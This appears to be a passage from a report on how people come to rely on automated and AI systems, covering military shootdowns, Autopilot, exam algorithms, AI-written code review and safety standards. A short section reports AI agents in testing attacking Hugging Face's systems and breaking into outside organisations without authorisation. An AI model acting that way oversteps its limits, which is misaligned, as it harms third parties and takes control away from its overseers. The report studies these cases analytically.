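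Auto-GCAS entered service in late 2014. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the first save the Air Force credited to the system was over Syria. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Most viewed the system favourably, and its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, helped build their trust. They also kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame its faults on hardware. This habit could hide a fault in the software.

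Most pilots had only heard about these rescues. In a survey of 142 operational pilots, about 12% had experienced an activation. The evidence that rescues raised trust also comes mainly from interviews with pilots, so it cannot separate the effect of the rescues from that of getting used to the system.

Greater trust could make pilots less careful. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects the system to save them every time might fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go. Ho and colleagues also found that the arrows could change how pilots fly. The system's designers estimated that it would have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of this kind, but they assumed pilots would fly as they had before.

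Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service. By the rule of three, the true failure rate under those conditions was probably below 0.18%. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. But a presentation published by the National Academies, on a study of about 500 F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018, describes activations outside testing as largely unknown. Nobody can calculate the system's reliability in service without knowing how often it acted when it should not have or failed to act when it should have.

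Shapiro reports that the Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. Lockheed Martin already counts 13 pilots saved. The forecast may have been too low, or some of those pilots might have recovered without the system. Pilots may also now take more risks and need saving more often. Comparing ground collisions and saves per flying hour before and after 2014 would help separate these explanations.

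The Air Force halted the program in the 1990s on the basis of accident data. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found in a 2003 review that the analysis had "no denominators". He added flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. His review helped revive the program.

### Twice as many code changes, fewer human reviews

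Software companies have detailed totals for calculating rates because their tools log every change. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company logs to study 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attributed only part of this rise, a factor of about 1.46, to adopting and using AI. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose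 when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, and they could not keep up.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
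| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers do not appear to have come to trust AI-written code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers seem to have had too much to read, and late in the study the company began to let some changes through with only an AI's approval. A company can therefore come to rely more on AI even if its engineers trust AI no more than before.

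He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. This share is a poor measure of quality because a change is easier to merge when fewer people examine it. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, is more important, and it fell slightly.

A steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers quickly undo changes that break the product. It is weak evidence about less obvious faults, because somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change rather than write a fix. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious fault and developers find and undo half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but developers find only a quarter of the faults, the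 revert rate is still 2%, while the share of changes with an undiscovered fault has tripled from 2% to 6%. With twice as many changes, there are six times as many undiscovered faults.

Counting bug fixes does not settle whether AI-written code has more faults. By April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired old faults that developers finally had time for, and others may have repaired new faults in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. But some faults take much longer to find. The missing certificate checks in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, for example, could go unnoticed for years, and neither measure would include them.

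This company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The review rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of the gap. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators" of AI agents, the review rate was below 30%.

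*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI were closed without an explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, the typical project merged almost none of its pull requests without review, whether people or AI agents wrote them. The results may differ partly because the second analysis calculated a rate for each project first, which kept a few huge projects from dominating the result.

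Projects merged 69% of AI-written tests without review, compared with 25% of AI-written bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often looks like a sensible use of the checking rule, since a bad test does not break the product, although it can let other faults through.

### What counts as a failure, and who publishes it

| Record | What it counts | Divided by | Who publishes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
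| Driverless taxis | Crashes, injuries and insurance claims | Miles driven | The operator, regulators and researchers | Most near misses |
| Auto-GCAS | Aircraft and pilots saved | Nothing | The Air Force and the manufacturer | Unwanted activations and failures to act |
| Code at He and colleagues' company | Reverts and later fixes | All pull requests | Researchers, without naming the company | Faults that nobody noticed |

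The taxi record is the easiest to check because several groups have counted different events and a crash usually involves someone outside the company. The software company's record is more detailed, but outsiders cannot inspect the data. The Auto-GCAS record is a count of successes, which shows that the system is useful but not how reliable it is.

Comparing rates that count different kinds of events can be badly misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, by the miles such cars drove in California. The result was 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. That makes the cars look only slightly safer than people, whereas the insurance studies found about a tenth as many claims. But the database includes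 near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police, as well as incidents outside California, where the cars' miles were not counted.

Armed forces can produce comparable records for aviation because a lost aircraft is hard to overlook and the services log flying hours. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety drew on hundreds of site visits and interviews for its public report on accidents. AFRL notes that the commission recommended collision-avoidance systems. A record for targeting AI would be harder to compile because someone would have to establish what each target was, including those nobody attacked. A military might also keep the results secret because an enemy could learn from them where the system fails.

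For automated marking in schools, the nearest equivalent to a revert is a mark that a teacher changes on appeal. Publishing the number of appeals would help, but a low number would have the same weakness as a low revert rate, because pupils have to suspect a mistake, know how to appeal and expect someone to listen. The pupils the system misjudges most may be the least likely to appeal. A school could learn more by having teachers re-mark a random sample of essays without seeing the AI's marks. It could then publish how often the two marks differed by a grade or more.

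## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators reconstruct a single failure in detail, often second by second. They can establish who saw a wrong reading, who believed it and whether anyone had time to object. But they already know the outcome, so missed warnings can look more obvious to them than they did to the people involved at the time.

### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying about 290 people from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner by radar and recorded it climbing steadily. Captain Rogers fired because his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

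The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

| Minutes after take-off | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A civilian code, about 6,000 feet, climbing | An operator reads a military code and reports a possible F-14 |
| 4 | About 7,000 feet, climbing | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises his hand in acknowledgement |
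| 5 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire at 20 miles, where he had planned to shoot |
| 6 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, climbing | An operator repeatedly reports falling altitude, and the captain decides to fire |
| 7 | About 13,000 feet, climbing | Two missiles leave the ship, and several operators later recall an altitude of about 7,800 feet |

The false identification began with a code from a transponder, a device on aircraft that answers radio queries. The operator selected the airliner as it took off, but his query device stayed on the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of following it. It probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground there. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence believed the military code because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both military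 and civilian codes. He had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the airliner was late.

The false altitude is harder to explain, because the operator who reported it had the correct figure on his console. The investigators thought he might have confused altitude with range. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new evidence to fit what they already believe. The captain's main adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report and testified that he had no reason to doubt the people who made it. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude.

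The ship had detected the airliner about seven minutes before he decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft was about ten miles away.

Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official investigation does not support that account. Aegis showed a climb and a civilian code, which any aircraft can send. Admiral Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The adviser never looked at the correct altitude, so he did not weigh and reject it. He placed too much trust in his colleagues, who had placed too much in a stray military code. The crew did underuse the system's altitude data, but "undertrust"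 leaves out most of what went wrong.

The reviewers also disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because it showed no sign of a fighter's radar, but it was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

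The investigation found no culpable conduct by the crew and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a battle. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. These judgements deserve some caution because the American military was judging its own people and had no access to the airliner's flight recorder.

### Two allied aircraft in the Iraq war

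The American Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They queried its transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

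The Tornado's transponder had failed without its crew knowing, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot computer used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on types used worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery also lacked the codes for a second kind of query that could have identified the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

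The British board of inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. But their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. The American investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

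Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that each grew more confident because the others reported the same thing. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the sources make mistakes independently. Two batteries that each raise a false alarm in one case in 1,000 will both do so in one case in a million if their errors are independent, but in one case in 1,000 if the same interference deceives both.

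Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, does attribute the false track to electromagnetic interference. Hawley is an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s. He writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any missile was fired. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch, without distinguishing between readying the launchers and firing them.

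### Who trusted Patriot too much

Most accounts attribute the Patriot shootdowns to overtrust, with good evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the soldiers were unable to question the sensor data.

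That last point counts against saying that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado overtrusted the system. They had a minute to act, no view of the wider situation and a procedure that called for them to fire. The term "overtrust" fits the Army better. By Hawley's account, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built for nuclear war, and the original guidance was that units should not use it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army became complacent and relied on the automatic mode anyway. Hawley says he argued for caution in 1992, without success.

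The usual explanation, that people trusted the system too much, fits the second shootdown even less well. Commanders had begun to doubt the system and had added a safeguard, which failed because an officer did not know, or forgot, what his order would make the system do. Less trust would not have helped him unless he also understood the controls better.

The Army also trusted Patriot without accounting for how rarely real missiles appeared. Patriot engaged 9 ballistic missiles in a war with about 41,000 allied flights. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about 4 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones, and nearly a third of all alarms would be wrong. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be wrong. A crew could sensibly fire on almost any alarm in the second war but not in the first, even though the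 software would be equally accurate in both.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which has a drawback when the incoming missile is real. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

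The study argues that such accidents often begin years earlier, when contractors finalize a design before the people who will use it have tried it. Hawley told its author that an insect landing on an early Patriot interface could change the settings, but the Army fielded it because the money had already been spent. The Vincennes incident also fits this argument. Investigators recommended studying ways to show altitude on the large screens, a change that would have helped the captain regardless of how much he trusted Aegis.

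Bad design probably explains only part of the risk. The study examines three accidents and one success, but other systems built the same way may have worked for decades without an accident, so these cases cannot show how much more dangerous the method is.

In a later case of the same kind of error, American forces mistook a Navy Super Hornet for one of the missiles Houthi forces were firing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, even though someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

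### A driver with seconds and students with days

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, crashed on a motorway in Mountain View, California. The car steered out of its lane into the space before an exit ramp and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 70 miles per hour, killing the driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in 2020 that the limits of Autopilot had caused a Tesla to leave its lane. It found that the driver had not reacted, probably because a game on his phone distracted him and he relied too much on the system. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The board also criticised Tesla for monitoring drivers' attention poorly.

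The driver had told his family that the car had steered towards the same spot before, so it is hard to blame the crash on ignorance of the fault that killed him. Knowing where a system fails helps a driver only if he is watching when he gets there.

In the summer of 2020, the pandemic forced the cancellation of A-level exams in England, which decide university places. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Except in small groups, the exam regulator Ofqual then used an algorithm to assign grades based on the ranking and the school's past results, adjusted for the students' earlier attainment. An outstanding student at a school that had rarely earned top grades could therefore be denied a top grade because of how earlier students had done.

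Almost 40% of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Many of these reductions may have been reasonable, since teachers had been generous overall. But as with essay marks, results can be about right on average and still be wrong for many individuals.

The driver could overrule the car instantly, but had only a few seconds to notice that he should. The students saw their grades at once and could compare them with their own work, but could not appeal directly against their teachers' ranking. They protested, and four days after publishing the A-level results the authorities let them have their teachers' grades where these were higher. By then some students had already lost their university places. The protests succeeded because the same algorithm had affected so many people on the same day. A pupil whose essay is misjudged by one school's marking software would not have so many others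 protesting with her.

### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

No public inquiry comparable to the Vincennes investigation has examined AI-supported targeting in Gaza or Iran, so the evidence comes mainly from interested parties and journalists.

Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that the army knew about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that some operators spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each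 target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of seconds-long decisions were probably wrong. Citing later press reporting, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the remedy would be different. Better training or more time could help an operator who approves targets without looking, which may be automation bias, but a commander who knowingly accepts one error in ten has chosen a threshold for p, and the remedy is to change the orders. Their explanation would not make the strikes any safer, because about 3,700 of the people marked would still have been marked wrongly if both reported figures are right.

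American forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, according to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite. The system combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. It reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an American unit of about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

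These figures measure speed and staffing, not accuracy. If the smaller team errs on the same proportion of targets but handles ten times as many, it makes ten times as many errors. Staff cuts may also remove the people who would have noticed some of those errors. Outsiders would need to know how many of Maven's suggested targets people rejected, and what the attacks hit, to judge whether commanders were right to rely on it.

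### Whether a system may do the task at all

Relying on a military system depends on more than its accuracy. In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over what the military could do with Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

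Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could make surveillance far more intrusive than lawmakers foresaw when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon argued that the law and the military's rules already set the limits, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. It declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and in March Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

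Anthropic's reliability argument is about p, so better test results could in principle answer it. Its surveillance argument is not about p, because a system that tracks citizens perfectly would be more objectionable than one that makes mistakes. The Pentagon's argument is about who has the authority to decide, which testing the model can't settle either.

AI systems can also exceed the authority people give them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI published an incident report in August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Nobody had authorised these actions. An agent can give correct answers and still act without permission, so a record of accurate work is weak evidence that it will stay within its limits.

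### The flights that landed safely

Accident reports seldom allow anyone to calculate a rate, and when they do, the rate depends on the denominator. The two Patriot shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 allied flights, the figure that would matter more to a pilot about to take off. They also make up 2 of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, or 18%, which would matter more to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm. Even the per-flight rate is only a rough guide, because many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several.

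The 1988 investigation lists warnings that American ships had given to other aircraft in the Gulf. The day before the disaster, USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. A month earlier, USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight to turn, and the pilot obeyed and nearly collided with another airliner. Nobody appears to have counted how often a crew rechecked the altitude and held fire, because those decisions caused no accident to investigate.

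## Safety standards: what each sector demands before a system is relied on

Pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS partly because they knew the engineers who built it. Most people who rely on an AI system never meet its makers, so they depend on standards that require someone to produce evidence. Standards differ in what evidence they require, who must produce it and for whom, whether it must exist before the system goes into use, and who can stop the system afterwards. A company that sells the same language model to a school, an engineering office and an army could need extensive evidence for one customer and almost none for another.

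### Schools: rules about marks, guidance about learning

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by intended use and counts four uses in education as high-risk: deciding who gets a place, assessing what students have learned, judging what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, state how accurate it is, and design it so a person can oversee and stop it. In education, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system, without an outside examiner. National authorities can later demand the provider's documents and order the system off the market.

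Schools will not have this protection until 2 December 2027. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law delayed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. An algorithm like the one that set England's A-level grades in 2020 might fall outside the Act, because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules people have written.

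Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer pupils' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies however accurate the system is.

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated in January 2026, sets out product safety standards for England in much more detail. A minister told Parliament that developers "must" meet these safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026). But the standards are guidance, and the binding duties come from laws such as those on data protection and online safety.

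Several standards are meant to prevent overtrust. Products should not express unjustified confidence, flatter pupils or tell them "You can trust me". They should also avoid phrases such as "I think" outside role-play. Suppliers should test each new version for safety before release and should not exaggerate what their tools can do.

English and EU rules could place conflicting demands on a supplier. Under the English standards, products for pupils should detect distress from pupils' language and behaviour, including late-night use and phrases such as "no one will help". A tool that analyses only typed messages could probably satisfy both sets of rules, but one that monitors a pupil's face through a webcam would need to qualify for the EU's exception.

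Neither set of rules requires proof that pupils learn. The Act's high-risk duties apply to systems that evaluate pupils, so they don't cover a chatbot that explains fractions without assessing anybody. The English standards come closer. By default, products should give hints before answers and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often pupils ask the AI to do the work for them. Suppliers should publish a plan for monitoring effects on children's development, including outcome measures and review dates. They should also have robust evidence for any claims they make, but a supplier that makes no claims about learning doesn't need evidence of it.

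The recommended design resembles the guarded tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey. Students who used that tutor did about as well on the exam as students who had only a textbook, so a product could follow the guidance on hints and avoid harm without teaching students more than a textbook would.

Proof would be affordable for a large supplier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

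2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.2² = 392 pupils

in each group. If the researchers assigned whole classes of 25, they would need more, because classmates tend to resemble each other. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, a common way of expressing a modest resemblance, the number rises by a factor of 3.4, to about 1,330 pupils in each group, or 107 classes in all. Repeating such a trial for every model update would be unrealistic. A regulator could require one trial of the teaching design, cheaper checks after each update, and a new trial if the design changed.

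Under England's standards, an automated marking product should perform consistently as intended and be tested with a realistic range of users. The standards set no maximum error rate. They require a complaints procedure for safety problems, but a pupil with a wrong grade needs someone to re-mark the essay.

### Engineering: from lines of code to examples

Engineering standards usually require more evidence where a failure would do more harm, in line with the checking rule. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels. Developers must meet 71 objectives if a software failure could be catastrophic, 26 if its effects would be minor, and none if it would not affect safety.

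Testing alone cannot provide enough evidence for software at the top level. Regulators expect catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours, and by the rule of three, showing that would take 3 billion hours without one. DO-178C therefore relies heavily on how developers build and check the software. They have to trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise it thoroughly. At the top level, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

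This evidence means much less for a neural network that recognises runways. The network performs the same kind of multiplication on every image, so processing one photograph can run nearly every line of its code. None of its millions of numbers corresponds to the requirement to recognise a wet runway at dusk. Developers train the network to meet that requirement with examples, and if they leave out wet runways, a complete test of the code will not reveal the omission.

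Several bodies have been writing standards to fill this gap.

| Document | Field | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Aviation | Data, training, explanation and monitoring for AI that assists people or works with them | Second edition in 2024; consultation on more formal provisions began in November 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | Aviation | A process for developing and approving products that use machine learning | Still a draft in late 2025 |
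| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Safety of AI components, building on existing vehicle standards | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step short of a full standard |
| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles | A safety case and its independent assessment | First edition in 2020, third in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Safety-related systems in general | Requirements, guidance and worked examples | Still a draft in late 2025 |

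EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has so far concentrated on models that stop learning before approval. Developers must describe the conditions in which the model will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. Inspectors can now trace a requirement to specific images, as they used to trace it to lines of code.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that preceded TS 22440, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class but need extra methods for the second. No known set of methods is adequate for the third. A large language model that checks beams probably belongs in the second or third class.

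Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting how much they rely on the model. For example, an AI might propose a beam, and a short conventional program might recalculate the bending moment and reject the beam if it is too weak. The firm can apply the old methods to the short program and needs to prove much less about the AI, though the program would not catch a wrong load in the specification.

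### Making the case for safety, and attacking it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case for the beam checker might begin with the claim that the program is safe for steel floor beams supported at each end, provided that an engineer confirms the loads with the client. Three claims would support this one: the program calculates correctly, engineers do confirm the loads, and nobody has changed the program since the tests. About 2,850 correct calculations might support the first claim, and a sample of project records might support the second. If the records show that engineers usually skip the call to the client, the argument fails even though the program has made no mistakes.

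The weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, found that its safety case had missed the danger because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe. A safety case should therefore state what evidence would prove it wrong, and someone with no stake in the answer should look for that evidence.

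UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case for a driverless vehicle. It also requires measurements in service that would reveal a false assumption in that case, but it does not set a maximum crash rate. American federal law does not require carmakers to follow UL 4600 or to get approval before selling a new model. They certify their own compliance with the federal vehicle standards, and the regulator can order a recall later.

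States can act sooner. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Pulling over after a collision is normally safe, so the taxi would have passed a test that checked only whether it did so.

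### The engineer who signs

For a building, the law relies on a named person who can lose her livelihood over the design. In the United States, a licensed engineer seals the structural drawings for most large buildings and is responsible for them, even if other people or software did the calculations. The EU AI Act adds little here because its high-risk list does not include ordinary building-design software.

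In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods that held them up had doubled the load on a connection. The engineers approved the drawings without calculating whether the connection would hold, and Missouri revoked the licences of two of them.

Liability gives the engineer a stronger reason to check, because she bears part of a loss that would otherwise fall on the occupants. The teacher in the earlier example, who stood to lose 2 when her student stood to lose 10, has no such reason. But liability does not make anyone better at finding errors, and it does little to protect the occupants if the firm gives its engineer more AI-produced designs than she can read.

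Under Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat that code as unverified, review it for subtle bugs and security flaws, and get a person's approval for AI-generated changes to any function critical to safety or security. They must also record which models and versions they used, so that investigators can find every program containing code from a faulty model.

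In principle, this guidance covers the missing certificate checks in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment. Whether anyone notices the flaw depends on the reviewer's knowledge and time. At the company studied by He and colleagues, reviewers couldn't keep up because the number of code changes per developer had doubled.

### Weapons: approval from above

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

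The second group must verify that the weapon was tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Lawyers must have reviewed it, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its data, use or surroundings that could make it fail. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or get further input from the operator. These requirements cover decoys and changing conditions, which a peacetime accuracy score does not measure.

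The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it gives no number for either. This is the acting rule, with officials choosing the values of B and L. Those officials belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasons.

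These officials might never review two of the systems in the accident and incident reports. Weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review if they target objects rather than people and an operator supervises them. Patriot in automatic mode seems to qualify, although it killed the crews of friendly aircraft. It must still meet the ordinary testing requirements.

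The review also does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A program that recommends targets counts either as part of such a weapon or as no weapon at all, even if the operator takes only 20 seconds to approve each recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would require changing the definition. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

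The directive requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define an appropriate level. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns. A Senate committee has since put the same phrase into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Enacting it would make the requirement harder for a later administration to drop, but would not clarify what level of judgment is appropriate.

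The text may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December. The memorandum also requires contracts or other means to prevent companies from disabling an AI system the military depends on, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. The dispute with Anthropic had raised this issue. Under this rule, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would have to persuade the military to act on it.

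Other Pentagon rules on AI are looser than the directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent the rest. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

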